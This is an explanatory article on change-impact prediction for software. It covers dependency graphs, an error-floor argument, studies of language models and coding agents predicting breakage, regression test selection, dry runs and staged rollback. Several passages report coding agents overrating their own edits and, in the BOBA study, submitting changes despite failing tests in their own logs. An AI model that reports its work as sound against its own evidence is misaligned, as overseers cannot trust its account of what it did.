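Even a perfect call graph would miss some of the ways components affect each other. Suppose an agent changes the billing service so that it stores amounts in cents instead of euros. The database column keeps its name and type, and the call graph stays the same, but a reporting service that reads the column will now show revenue a hundred times too high.

Load can have a similar effect. An agent might add one database query for each invoice, which does no harm on a quiet day. At the end of the month, the same code could run enough extra queries to use up the database's connections and slow down services unrelated to invoices.

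The best safeguard for configuration is a schema, which lists the permitted settings and values. *Misconfiguration prevention and error cause detection for distributed-cloud applications* (Ranković, 2024) describes a system that blocks any setting that violates its schema before an application can load it. Ranković notes that an application can still fail if the schema is incomplete or a permitted value exposes a bug. In the HBase case, a schema that required a positive number of minutes would have accepted both the faulty timeout and the corrected one.

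A company can also give the predictor configuration files, database contents, and measurements of traffic and delay, which reveal many couplings that are hidden in the code. The limits of static analysis are therefore not limits on prediction in general. But someone has to know that a coupling exists in order to record it, and next month's load is still a forecast, whatever data the predictor has.

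### Consumers that tolerate a change

Ochoa and colleagues measured how often clients of Java libraries tolerate a change. They sorted the clients into those that used no changed element, those that used one but still worked, and those that used one and broke. In a sample of 15,701 cases, 7.9% of clients would have broken on moving to the library's next release.

The gap between reach and breakage is also large in other languages. Chen and colleagues cite a study of Pharo in which changes could have affected 61% of client systems, but 5% reacted. Part of that gap is probably because many clients never installed the new version. Services inside one company often can't stay on the old version. When a new version of the billing service goes live, for example, the shipping service immediately starts receiving its responses.

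A small share of breaking changes can affect many clients. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (2023) found that 96.9% of breaking changes in Go libraries affected no client program, but a few changes to popular functions caused most of the harm, and about a third of client programs were affected by at least one breaking change.

One reply to this premise is to analyse the consumers' code as well. Ochoa and colleagues' tool, Maracas, locates the exact lines in a consumer that use a changed element. Most of the consumers in their study were safe because they had no such lines, while those that did were very likely to break. For removed or renamed elements, then, static analysis can often determine whether a consumer will tolerate the change, provided that it covers the consumers' code as well as the graph. It is much less useful for changes in behaviour,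 where the same line of consumer code may work or fail depending on what its author expected.

### The error floor

Su and colleagues derive a lower limit on the error of any predictor whose only inputs are the extracted graph and the proposed change. Missing edges and differences in tolerance together cause this limit.

Consider one component, and all the systems that share the same extracted graph and face the same change. Let p be the share of those systems in which the component breaks. The predictor has identical inputs in all of them, so it must give the same answer each time: a number q between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance of breakage. Where the component breaks, the squared error is (1 − q)². Where it survives, the squared error is q². The average is:

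p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² disappears if the predictor gives exactly q = p. The term p(1 − p) does not contain q, so no choice of prediction can reduce it. It is the variance of the outcome, a measure of how much the result differs among systems that look the same. Adding up the components and averaging over all graphs and changes gives the general result:

expected squared error ≥ expected value of Var(B | G, a)

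Here B is the set of components that break, G is the extracted graph, a is the change, and Var is the sum of the components' variances once G and a are known.

Suppose a bookshop and a florist each run billing, shipping and email services. In both companies' dependency graphs, shipping depends on billing, and email has no path to billing. Both companies then rename billing's `cust` field. At the bookshop, shipping breaks because it reads `cust`, while email keeps working because it never contacts billing. At the florist, shipping keeps working because it doesn't use `cust`, but email breaks because it requests invoices from billing. The florist's graph misses this dependency because the email service builds the web address for those requests at runtime.

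If the two kinds of system are equally common, three possible predictions have these squared errors:

| Prediction for shipping and email | Bookshop | Florist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| graph search: 1 and 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| nothing breaks: 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| even chances: 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each service breaks in half of the systems, so each adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the floor, and the even prediction's average error equals the floor of 0.5. That is half the average error of the graph search. Neither company can tell from the even prediction which service will fail, but it is a reason to test both services, and a test would show which one fails.

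Training a predictor can bring q closer to p, but only further information can lower p(1 − p). For example, reading the consumers' code would show that the florist's shipping service ignores `cust`. The language model that Su and colleagues train also receives the results of earlier checks, which can lower p(1 − p) if they help predict the outcome.

The floor set by the inequality can be low. If a component breaks in 2% of the systems that share a graph, it contributes only about 0.02. Real companies also rarely have identical graphs, but one company's graph can stay the same while the effect of a change differs over time. If the shipping team starts to read `cust` from invoices that its service already requests, the service graph gains no new edge, but renaming that field will now cause a failure when it would have been harmless last month.

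### How much of a system the graph covers

Su and colleagues measured the effect of missing edges in synthetic systems, each with four to seven services, a shared library and, in most cases, a database. A program generated the systems, so the researchers had both the true dependency graph and an incomplete version like one an extraction tool might produce. Across 90 test changes, 34.8% of the broken consumers were connected to the change only through a dependency missing from the incomplete graph.

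They also searched five graphs of increasing detail, each of which kept the relations of the one before:

| Relations in the graph | Average number of edges | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| which component owns what | 27.3 | 1.000 | 0.167 |
| plus package and function imports | 42.2 | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| plus API calls and data formats | 46.9 | 1.000 | 0.495 |
| plus all other static relations | 70.0 | 0.778 | 0.574 |
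| plus deployment settings and calls that static extraction missed | 96.7 | 0.803 | 0.691 |

The type of edge mattered more than the number of edges. Adding edges for API calls and data formats almost doubled recall, with fewer than five new edges per graph on average. The other static relations added 23 edges, but raised recall by only 0.079 and produced the first false alarms. Even the fullest graph missed 31% of the effects. Some of these had no static edge, because the generator includes failures that spread only through behaviour or delay. For instance, half of the time, switching a feature on or off breaks the services that call the feature's owner.

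All of these shares depend on settings the experimenters chose. Their generator drops 60% of the links from services to the database data they read, 35% of API calls and 30% of event subscriptions, but only 5% of function imports and no package dependencies. Su and colleagues based these rates on how real extraction tools fail, but different rates would have changed the 34.8% figure. A precision of 1.000 is far above what Musco and colleagues measured on real Java programs, which suggests that the synthetic systems are much tidier than real ones.

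Su and colleagues' tests on real libraries do not depend on the generator. Each change had to pass the library's own tests before the researchers ran the test suites of packages that use the library. In 137 of 984 cases, or about 14%, the change caused a failure that the extracted graph had missed. That is a share of all the changes tested, including harmless ones, so it is not comparable with the 34.8%, which is a share of broken consumers. The researchers also created the changes for the experiment, so everyday edits may cause such failures more or less often.

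## How well language models predict what a change will break

Unlike a graph search, a language model can read the edit, so in principle it can tell a new comment from a renamed field. It may also use names or settings in the code to find a coupling that is missing from the graph.

Researchers have tested this ability with three tasks: naming the other code that needs editing, naming the components that will fail, and labelling the change as defective or not. The first two match the two meanings of impact analysis, while the third doesn't identify any components. A good score on one task is weak evidence about the others. For instance, a programmer may need to update a test that still passes, and a service can fail even though nobody working on the change has permission to edit it.

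### Naming the code that needs editing

In *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025) tested GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini on 40 past commits from 14 open-source Java projects. Two of the researchers separately identified each commit's seeds, the main changes that made other edits necessary, and the edits that followed from them. After settling their differences, they had 192 pairs of seeds and resulting edits. In one commit, a developer had changed a counter from a plain integer to an `AtomicInteger`. A program must create an `AtomicInteger` before using it, so the class's constructor had to change too.

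The models received the names of the seed elements and a GitHub link to the project as it stood before the commit. They had to return the full name of every other element that would need to change, and only exact matches counted. GPT-5's median F1 was 0, so it named no correct elements for at least half of the commits. Its upper-quartile F1, which the best quarter of commits reached or exceeded, was 0.22. When the prompt also included the text of the seed edits, the median stayed at 0 but the upper quartile rose to 0.40. For GPT-5-mini, the upper quartile was 0 without the edits and 0.04 with them.

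Much of this failure may come from the set-up. The first prompt didn't include the edit, and knowing only that a counter has changed isn't enough to tell whether the constructor must change too. The models could see the code only by opening GitHub pages through web search, which is a poor way to find every caller of a function. For 22 of the 40 commits in the second experiment, GPT-5-mini never opened a folder from the right version of the code. The scoring was also strict, since an answer with one wrong parameter type counted as both a false alarm and a miss.

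The same group later removed some of these obstacles. Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026), in *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, labelled 1,931 changed elements in 263 commits. They gave each model the bug report, the seed edits and a starting list from static analysis, which contained the direct callers and callees of each changed method and similar close connections. The model could delete elements from the list or add new ones. These are the average scores:

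| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with looser name matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| static analysis alone | 0.158 | 0.235 | 0.146 | 0.156 |
| with GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.158 | 0.185 |
| with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.319 | 0.231 | 0.224 | 0.270 |
| with Qwen3 Coder Plus | 0.322 | 0.286 | 0.252 | 0.285 |
| with Gemini 2.5 Flash in three steps | 0.329 | 0.338 | 0.291 | 0.333 |

The models mostly helped by removing false alarms. In the three-step version, one prompt gathers evidence about each element, the next revises the list and the last formats it. This version also raised recall, but the experiment does not separate the effect of dividing the work from that of the extra computation. Looser matching, which ignores parameters and package names, added only about four points to the best score, so strict naming explains little of the remaining error. Even with looser matching, a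 model sometimes had to guess the name of a method that did not exist yet, because the labels include methods that the developers added.

Some of the remaining error comes from inconsistent labels. When three researchers independently labelled the same 100 commits, any two agreed on only 51% of the elements that at least one had marked as impacted. Scoring one researcher's labels against another's would therefore give an F1 of about 0.68 (2J / (1 + J), where J is the 51% overlap). A model would struggle to beat that, but 0.29 is far below it.

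The models also sometimes gave different answers when run again on identical input. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned the same list three times for 262 of the 263 commits, Qwen3 Coder Plus for 110 and GPT-5.4 Mini for 57. A gate built on GPT-5.4 Mini might therefore make different decisions about the same change on different runs.

None of these models could search the repository, and agents that can are much better at naming functions. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agent Codex used plain text search, its first five guesses included every function that needed editing in 83.2% of 274 bug-fixing tasks. However, Codex started from a bug report and looked for where to make the repair, which is a different problem from finding the consequences of an edit.

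*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test. The researchers took 314 past commits from ten Java projects, gave coding agents the new program code with the old tests, and asked them to update the tests. The agents could search the whole project and run anything in it. The researchers then compared the tests the agents changed with those the developers had changed. Seven combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3 Codex, had F1 scores between 0.457 and 0.494.

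The average F1 was 0.60 for tests that the change broke, 0.53 for places that needed a new test, and 0.36 for stale tests, which still pass but no longer check the right thing. For example, one commit to jsoup, a library for processing web pages, changed how it indents its output. Several tests failed, but `unwrap` still passed because it strips line breaks before comparing the text. The developer rewrote it anyway. The agents mostly ran the tests and repaired whatever failed, so they had no signal that a test like `unwrap` needed updating.

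The agents could watch the tests fail, so the 0.60 for broken tests doesn't really measure prediction. It also doesn't measure how many failures they overlooked, because an agent lost points for editing a test that the developers had left alone, even if the edit was sensible. Shang and colleagues concluded from the narrow spread between models that the task itself is the bottleneck. Another possible reason for the narrow spread is that developers' choices about which tests to rewrite are partly a matter of taste.

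A comparison list of every test that directly used a changed element had a recall of 0.66, higher than any agent's, but a precision of 0.02, with more than 39,000 false alarms. The agents had a precision of about 0.4 and a recall between 0.53 and 0.59. Reading the code removed most of the false alarms and lowered recall modestly. These results make it likely that the set-up explains much of GPT-5's median of 0, although no study has repeated the original test with only the repository access changed.

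### Labelling a change as defective

A model has to account for the direction of an edit to label a change as defective or clean. Adding a check that a value exists before the program uses it is usually a fix, while removing that check usually introduces a bug, even though both edits contain the same lines.

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ReDef*, tested whether code models can tell defective edits from clean ones. They collected 3,164 defective and 10,268 clean edits, each confined to one function, from 22 C and C++ projects. An edit counted as defective if a developer had later reverted it because it caused a problem. They used GPT-4o to screen out reverts made for other reasons, based on the commit messages and code. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the defective labels by hand and judged 92 correct.

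They then trained four fairly small models on the data. CodeBERT, the smallest, had the best F1 at 0.397, with a precision of 0.31 and a recall of 0.56. That is barely better than calling every edit defective, which requires no model. Because about 24% of the edits are defective, that rule has a precision of 0.24, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.38. Qwen2.5, the largest of the four at 7 billion parameters, scored below the rule, with an F1 of 0.354.

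In the main experiment, the researchers swapped the markers for added and deleted lines in the test data, so a fix looked like the introduction of a bug but kept its original label. A model that based its predictions on what the edits did should have started to give wrong answers. But CodeBERT's F1 fell only from 0.395 to 0.392, and Qwen2.5's from 0.354 to 0.341. The researchers also swapped the pre-edit and post-edit versions of the function in about half of the test cases, which made no noticeable difference to either model's results.

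F1 scores this close to the simple rule's had little room to fall, so they are weak evidence on their own. A better measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and is about 0.24 here for a random ranking. CodeBERT scored 0.335 with both the correct and the reversed marks. It ranked edits somewhat better than chance, but did no better when the marks correctly showed which lines the edit had added. The model was probably responding to the kind of code involved. Such a signal could help a company choose which changes to review, but it could not distinguish an agent's repair from the mistake it fixed.

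Nam and colleagues did not test the much larger models that run today's coding agents, and those models may well notice a reversed edit. Their labels also record defects that developers caught and reverted, not the production incidents on which Meta trains its risk models.

### Training on executed changes

Ordinary training data contains a great deal of code but few records of what each change broke in other systems. Su and colleagues create such records by running changes, and then train their predictor, the Software World Model, on the results:

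1. Restore a test system to a known state.
2. Propose several changes, such as a plausible one, a risky one and one that is subtly wrong.
3. Run each change from that same state and record which components break.
4. Choose further changes near components where the graph search has often been wrong, and repeat.
5. Train a language model to predict the recorded outcomes.

All the changes in a group start from the same state, so any difference in damage comes from the changes themselves. An ordinary record of an agent's work doesn't allow this comparison because it contains only one change from each state.

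The model reads a description of the change, the part of the dependency graph within two steps of it, and the results of any earlier checks. It returns a list of the components that will break, together with the type of failure and the dependency responsible. Training begins with 200 steps in which the model learns to reproduce recorded answers. In the next 250 steps, it writes six answers to each prompt, a program scores them against what happened, and the training makes the better answers more likely. In the main configuration, the score is:

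score = 0.2 × (correct format) + F1 of the predicted and actual broken components

The language model is tiny, with half a billion parameters. The table compares it with a search of the same incomplete graph. The first three rows give F1, and the last gives the study's score for breaks that the graph could explain:

| Test | Software World Model | Graph search |
|---|---|---|
| synthetic systems, all changes | 0.571 | 0.431 |
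| synthetic systems, hidden dependencies | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| real libraries, hidden dependencies | 0.198 | 0.137 |
| real libraries, recorded dependencies | 0.575 | 0.675 |

The overall gain on synthetic systems appeared in all three training runs, with F1 between 0.537 and 0.611. When few changes were executed, the gain depended on which ones were chosen. With 100 executed changes, selecting them for their likely value gave the model an F1 of 0.529, while picking them at random gave 0.399, which is worse than the graph search.

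When the generator of the synthetic systems hides a dependency by removing a call between two services from the graph, it leaves a weaker clue, such as a setting that contains the other service's address. A model can learn what these clues mean, but real code may contain fewer of them, or less regular ones.

The model scored 0.198 on real libraries it had not seen in training, counting only the 137 of 984 changes whose damage the graph had missed. That is about 45% higher than the graph search's score, but far too low to justify clearing a change for release. Most of the improvement came from adding a description of how each dependent package uses the changed element to the prompt. Without that description, the model scored 0.142, almost the same as the graph search. This is consistent with the error floor, which only new information can lower.

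A single score for all 984 changes would not be very informative, because most of them broke nothing and a predictor that always answers "no failures" would also score well. Scores also depended heavily on the layout of the prompt. One version that asked about each package separately scored 0 on recorded dependencies, and putting the information about the changed interface first raised the score to 0.586.

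The Software World Model was worse than the graph search at finding failures along recorded dependencies, on both synthetic systems and real libraries. A larger model with 1.5 billion parameters closed this gap on the real libraries, scoring 0.689 against the graph search's 0.675, but that was a single training run. The Software World Model was also often wrong about components that the graph did not connect to the change. Across nine trained versions, these components made up 85% of its misses and 96% of its false alarms on synthetic systems. A sensible gate would keep the graph search and use the model to look for additional failures.

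A much simpler method, logistic regression, also had a higher F1 on the synthetic systems. It turns a weighted sum of a few inputs into a probability. The inputs were the kind of change, the number and type of each component's connections, and the component's distance from the change in the graph. Like the language model, it learned from executed changes, so the records of what broke may matter more than the language model that learns from them. But the synthetic systems follow simple rules. Renaming a field, for example, directly breaks exactly those callers that read it. The ability to read code may help more on systems written by people.

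The reinforcement learning stage is open to doubt as well, since a version with only supervised training had an F1 of 0.608.

In a separate experiment, Su and colleagues used a trained model with 3 billion parameters as the agent. Before releasing a change, the agent listed the components at risk and chose which of them to update. On real libraries, training raised the share of affected components that the agent listed from 28% to 50% and cut the average number of components left broken per task from 0.39 to 0.31. Two comparison models, trained to predict what an agent will see after its own actions, listed 38% and 45% of affected components. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning about execution in general, and the researchers note that they would need a further control to isolate the effect of their method.

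### Whether an agent can judge its own edit

The easiest predictor to use is the agent that made the change. A company could ask it what the edit will break and let the change proceed if the answer is "nothing". The value of that answer depends on whether it is independent of the checks the agent has already made. Suppose an agent's tests miss 30% of harmful changes and its forecasts also miss 30%. If the two fail independently, only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of harmful changes get past both. But if both rest on the same misreading of the code, the forecasts miss the same changes as the tests, and 30% still get past both.

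*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an agent running GPT-5.4 predicted the effects of its own edits. The agent repeatedly edited a harness (the instructions, tools and supporting code that surround a model). With each edit, it listed the tasks that the edit should fix and those it might break, and the paper compared these predictions with the results of the next round of 89 tasks. The agent predicted fixes with 33.7% precision and 51.4% recall. It predicted regressions with 11.8% precision and 11.1% recall, about twice the level of random guessing.

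These figures imply that a given task had roughly a 6% chance of getting worse after an edit. The chance was twice as high when the agent had warned about the task, so a warning was a reason to look more closely. Without a warning, the chance was less than half a percentage point below the 6% baseline, so a gate that approved edits because the agent gave no warning would gain almost nothing.

The agent may have predicted fixes much better than new failures because it designed each edit around the failures it wanted to fix and examined other tasks less closely. Luck is a less likely explanation because it affects fixes too. Still, an agent does not solve the same task every time, so some tasks will have started failing by chance, and no forecast could have predicted those. The agent's habit would be just as harmful in edits to a billing service, though these differ from edits to a harness.

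Other studies ask whether an agent can tell if its change does what it should, which is an easier question than what else the change will break. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks and then asked a second copy of each model to estimate the chance that the finished code was correct:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Ability to separate good from bad |
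|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The last column gives the chance that a correct change gets a higher estimate than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is random guessing. A company can correct for overconfidence by scaling every estimate down, but this doesn't improve a score near 0.5 because the order of the changes stays the same.

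Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs helped in some cases. One change to OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, was supposed to make a new identifier appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer gave the change an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the identifier from the output, and gave it 25%, and the change did fail. Across all tasks, the bug-hunting prompt raised the score in the last column to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini, but did not raise it for GPT. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

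Using a different model as the reviewer does not guarantee independence either. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own work 23 percentage points higher than another model's, but Gemini rated GPT's work above its own, and the reviewer was overconfident in every pairing. When the three models predicted success or failure before starting, they gave the same verdict on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared verdicts were right. Asking one model repeatedly has a similar weakness. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports that when an agent consistently submits wrong repairs for a bug, its separate attempts tend to arrive at the same wrong repair. A majority vote among those attempts would then select that repair.

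The tests that an agent chooses or writes can also reflect its misunderstanding. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to a program in stages. When the agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the code passed a hidden set of tests only 52.7% of the time. For stages that followed a failed stage, the figure was 24.5%. The agents, which included Claude Opus 5.5, rarely noticed that they were building on faulty code.

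Sometimes the agent already has evidence that its change fails and does not act on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 requests on which coding agents had failed. In at least 43 of them, a test that failed in the final grading had also failed in the agent's own latest result for it. A short program that reads the test log could have stopped those changes without predicting anything.

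## Running the change instead of predicting its effects

A company can also run a change to find out what it does. Test results, error logs and comparisons between updated and old servers are execution-based evidence, meaning records of what the changed code did, whereas a graph search or a language model only predicts what it will do. Running the change can avoid the error floor because the outcome depends on facts missing from the dependency graph, such as the florist's hidden link between email and billing.

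However, a run shows only what happened under its own conditions. A coding agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds the agent's repository and little else. Tests there often use stand-ins for other services, and a stand-in the agent wrote will accept whichever field name the agent chose. A staging environment is a copy of the system that also runs the other services, but usually with less data and artificial traffic. Running the change on a small part of the live system exposes it to real data and traffic, but failures there affect real customers.

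### Selecting regression tests

Regression testing means rerunning a project's existing tests after a change, though most of those tests usually have nothing to do with the change. *Names Are All You Need* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2026) cites a study of 13,961 sets of changes in which about 7.8% to 17.4% of tests were relevant to a typical change. Regression test selection tries to run the relevant tests and skip the rest.

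In 1997, Rothermel and Harrold, in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, called a selection safe if it includes every existing test that can expose a fault in the changed program. Their method has four steps:

1. Run every test on the old program and record the path it takes through the code.
2. Build a control flow graph of the old version and of the new one, showing which statements can follow which.
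3. Follow both graphs from the start until the statements differ.
4. Select every test that reached that point in the old program.

One example is a function that averages the numbers in a file. Its three tests use an empty file, a file containing −1, which should produce an error message, and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. A programmer adds a statement to the code that handles errors and mistakenly deletes one from the code that handles valid numbers. The method selects the second and third tests and skips the first, because it never reaches either change.

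The method is provably safe because a test that executes exactly the same statements as before, with nothing else changed, must produce the same output and so can't expose a new fault. Any test that can expose one must run new code or have run code that no longer exists, and the method selects all such tests. It may also select some that expose nothing. Rothermel and Harrold point out that no algorithm can always pick exactly the fault-revealing tests, which is the same kind of limit that Rice's theorem puts on static analysis.

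The condition that nothing else has changed is strict. *On the Interaction between Test-Suite Reduction and Regression-Test Selection Strategies* (2022) lists the platform and environment among the factors that must stay constant. Tests whose results depend on timing violate the condition, and so do many changes outside the code. For example, if an agent shortens a timeout in a settings file, the program's code stays the same, so a method that compares only code selects no tests.

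Safety also depends on which tests exist. A selection that includes every billing test is safe by definition, even if none of those tests would fail when renaming `cust` breaks the shipping service.

Safe selection is harder in Python, where the type of a variable is often unknown until the program runs. NameRTS, a tool built by Wang and colleagues, avoids the problem by matching names. If a test mentions `apply`, the tool treats every function called `apply` as a possible dependency, then follows the names inside those functions in the same way. To limit the list, it drops some matches that no earlier run of the test used and others that the surrounding file or class makes impossible.

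On 500 commits from ten projects, NameRTS skipped 69.9% of test files on average and cut testing time by 45.6%. It selected every affected test for 99.6% of commits, compared with 76.6% for an older tool that tracks dependencies between whole files. A test counted as affected if it ran changed code, so these figures cover which tests a change reaches within one project, not which tests it breaks.

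Some companies trade some safety for speed by running only some of their tests. In 2019 Facebook reported on a system that learned from past results which tests a change was likely to fail. It halved the cost of testing while still catching over 95% of individual test failures and over 99.9% of faulty changes. The second figure is higher because one failing test is enough to expose a faulty change. If the system skipped each failing test independently 5% of the time, it would miss one in 20 changes that fail a single test, but only one in 8,000 that fail three. Changes that break only one test, perhaps in a distant part of the system, are therefore the most likely to get through. The figures don't include faulty changes that no test can catch.

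### Giving an agent a map of the tests

TDAD, the tool by Alonso and colleagues, makes test selection part of the agent's own work by ranking tests by their links to changed code. It builds a graph of the code, then links tests to source files mainly by name, so `test_invoice.py` goes with `invoice.py`. If no name matches exactly, it shortens the test's name until one does, and if several files match, it prefers the one in the nearest folder.

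The agent receives the map as a text file with one line per source file. Its instructions, which run to 20 lines, are to fix the bug, search the map for related tests, run them and repair any failures. The map is a static prediction of the change's reach, and the evidence from execution comes from the tests the agent runs.

Alonso and colleagues tested TDAD on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 past problems from 12 Python projects. Each task has hidden tests that a correct repair should make pass, and regression tests that passed before the repair and should still pass after it. The main experiment used the first 100 tasks and Qwen3-Coder, a model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to run on consumer hardware. The agent had up to 15 minutes per task. One group of runs used an ordinary prompt, another added instructions to write tests before code, and a third also had the test map:

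| | Ordinary prompt | Test-first instructions | Instructions and test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Changes produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Regression tests | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
| Regression tests that failed | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Share that failed | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Changes that broke at least one test | 26 | 25 | 25 |

The share of regression tests that failed fell by 70%, from 6.08% to 1.82%. But the share of changes that broke something did not fall, at 30% with the ordinary prompt (26 of 86) and 34% with the map (25 of 74). A gate that blocks any change with a failing test would have blocked almost the same number of changes in both cases.

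Most of the reduction comes from two tasks in astropy, an astronomy library. With the ordinary prompt, the agent broke all 322 regression tests in one task and all 80 in the other, which account for 402 of the 562 failures. With the map, it broke 12 of the 322 and produced no code change for the other task. Without these two tasks, the failure rates are nearly the same, at 1.8% (160 of 8,843) with the ordinary prompt and 1.7% (143 of 8,214) with the map.

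Alonso and colleagues prefer to count broken tests because a change that breaks 322 is worse than one that breaks a single test. That is reasonable, but the count is a crude measure of severity, since a single error that stops a file from loading can fail every test that uses the file. Counting tests also makes the result for test-first instructions fragile, because four tasks account for 683 of the 799 failures in that group, and for two of those tasks the agent with the ordinary prompt had produced no change that could fail.

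Tasks without a change don't count towards the failure rate, and their number rose from 14 to 26 with the map. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent avoided making changes when the map showed a high risk. But the test-first instructions alone left 25 tasks without a change, so the instructions are a more likely cause than the map. The drop from 31 resolved tasks to 29 is too small to mean much, and the study reports no significance tests.

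In a second experiment, a different agent and model attempted 25 tasks. The map raised the number of resolved tasks from 6 to 8 and the number of changes from 10 to 17. No change caused a regression, with or without the map, so the experiment cannot show whether the map prevents regressions.

SWE-bench Verified also no longer reliably measures what the strongest models can do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Leading models could also recite some of the original repairs, which were in their training data. Epoch AI, a research group, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* results page "Flawed".

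These problems affect the resolution figures more than the regression figures, because most of the flaws OpenAI describes are in the tests for the repair itself. Each of TDAD's comparisons also used the same model for both groups. The bigger open question is whether a map helps a frontier agent, which can search a repository well and take in far more text than the small models in these experiments.

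### Tests that the agent does not choose

TDAD relies on the agent to run the tests. *PerfAgent* (2026), a system that makes slow code faster, has a separate controller run them. After each attempt, the controller uses a record of which code each test has run to select the tests that the edit affects, runs them, and returns any failures to the agent. Compared with running every test, this cut the number of tests run by 66% to 99% on one benchmark and by 47% to 98% on another. It also led to a correct final change more often than letting the agent choose the tests.

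An outside check is useful because agents keep breaking code that worked. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* tested ten agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. After each request, hidden tests checked all the work so far, but the agent did not see the results. In 23% to 43% of attempts at a chain, depending on the model, the agent broke a test that had previously passed. The agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake, probably because they were based on the same misreadings as the code, a risk that *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) also describes.

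BOBA then told each agent when its work had failed the hidden tests and allowed one repair. The average share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. In a further trial with two models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of reporting only that the work had failed. When an agent was wrongly told that its work had failed, the work still passed after the repair about 98% of the time. However, with repairs allowed, the share of chains in which something broke along the way rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, so a gate should rerun the regression tests after every repair.

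It should probably also keep some tests hidden from the agent. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an experiment in which agents saw the correct tests for a bug while they worked. Some of their changes passed those tests but failed regression tests the agents had not seen.

### Dry runs

Many companies describe their servers, networks and databases in files, and a tool makes the real system match the files. A change to such a file can do damage that ordinary tests don't cover. A dry run shows what the tool would do without making the changes. In Terraform, a widely used tool of this kind, the `plan` command checks the state of the existing resources, compares it with the files, and lists what Terraform would create, alter or delete.

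A Terraform plan can expose consequences that are hard to see in the edit. Some cloud services, for example, can't turn on disk encryption for an existing database server, so Terraform would delete the server and create a new, empty one. The plan lists this deletion even though the edit is only one line long. A simple rule to hold any plan that deletes stored data would catch the change without any estimate of risk.

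A plan lists changes to resources, but not the effects on programs that use them. Closing a network port appears as one small change, even if three services send traffic through it. The real run can also fail halfway because the tool lacks a permission, the account has reached a limit, or someone changed the system after the dry run.

### Staged release and rollback

In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the software blogger paddo (2026) describes several schedules for staged releases. Vercel, which hosts websites, gives a new version to 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users in turn, for six hours each. Amazon starts with one machine and takes most of a week to reach every region. Stripe deployed its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases for failing their checks, while keeping reliability above 99.999%. Stripe has not disclosed how many of the rollbacks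 were false alarms.

Figures like these support an argument that companies should spend less effort on prediction and more on undoing mistakes quickly. The expected harm of a change is roughly:

expected harm = chance of failure × share of users exposed × time until rollback × harm per minute if everyone is exposed

If a faulty change reaches 5% of users for six minutes instead of all users for two hours, the harm falls by a factor of 400. To match that, a gate that relied on prediction alone would have to prevent 99.75% of the harm, and no predictor described so far comes close. Rollback also works on failures that nobody foresaw, including those that spread through hidden dependencies.

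The argument gets stronger as more changes are merged without any review. Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, which paddo cites, show a 31.3% rise in such changes.

But the calculation assumes that the failure shows up early, while few users have the new version, and that restoring the old code ends the harm. Three hard cases each violate at least one of these assumptions:

| | Dropped database table | Message already sent | Slow memory leak |
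|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox tests | pass unless a test reads the table | can record the message without sending it | usually end too soon |
| Dry run | shows the deletion but not every reader | can show the text and the number of recipients | shows nothing |
| Staged release | cannot limit the loss if all users share the table | limits the number of recipients | reveals the leak if it lasts long enough or tracks memory use |
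| Rollback | restores the code but not the data | cannot recall the message | frees the memory |

### Effects that rollback cannot undo

Suppose an agent deletes an old invoice table because nothing in its repository uses it. Some databases, including PostgreSQL, let an engineer run the deletion as a trial and then cancel it. The trial normally fails if another table or a stored query in the same database depends on the invoice table, but it doesn't detect that a yearly tax report in another repository uses it.

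The company can restore the table from a backup, but this may take hours, and the backup won't contain rows written since it was made. As paddo points out, switching a feature off doesn't help when the old version of the code reads a column that no longer exists. The recommended order is to add the replacement first and remove the original only after both have worked side by side for some time. In the invoice case, the company could also block access to the table for a full year before deleting it, so that any program that still needs the table fails while the data still exist.

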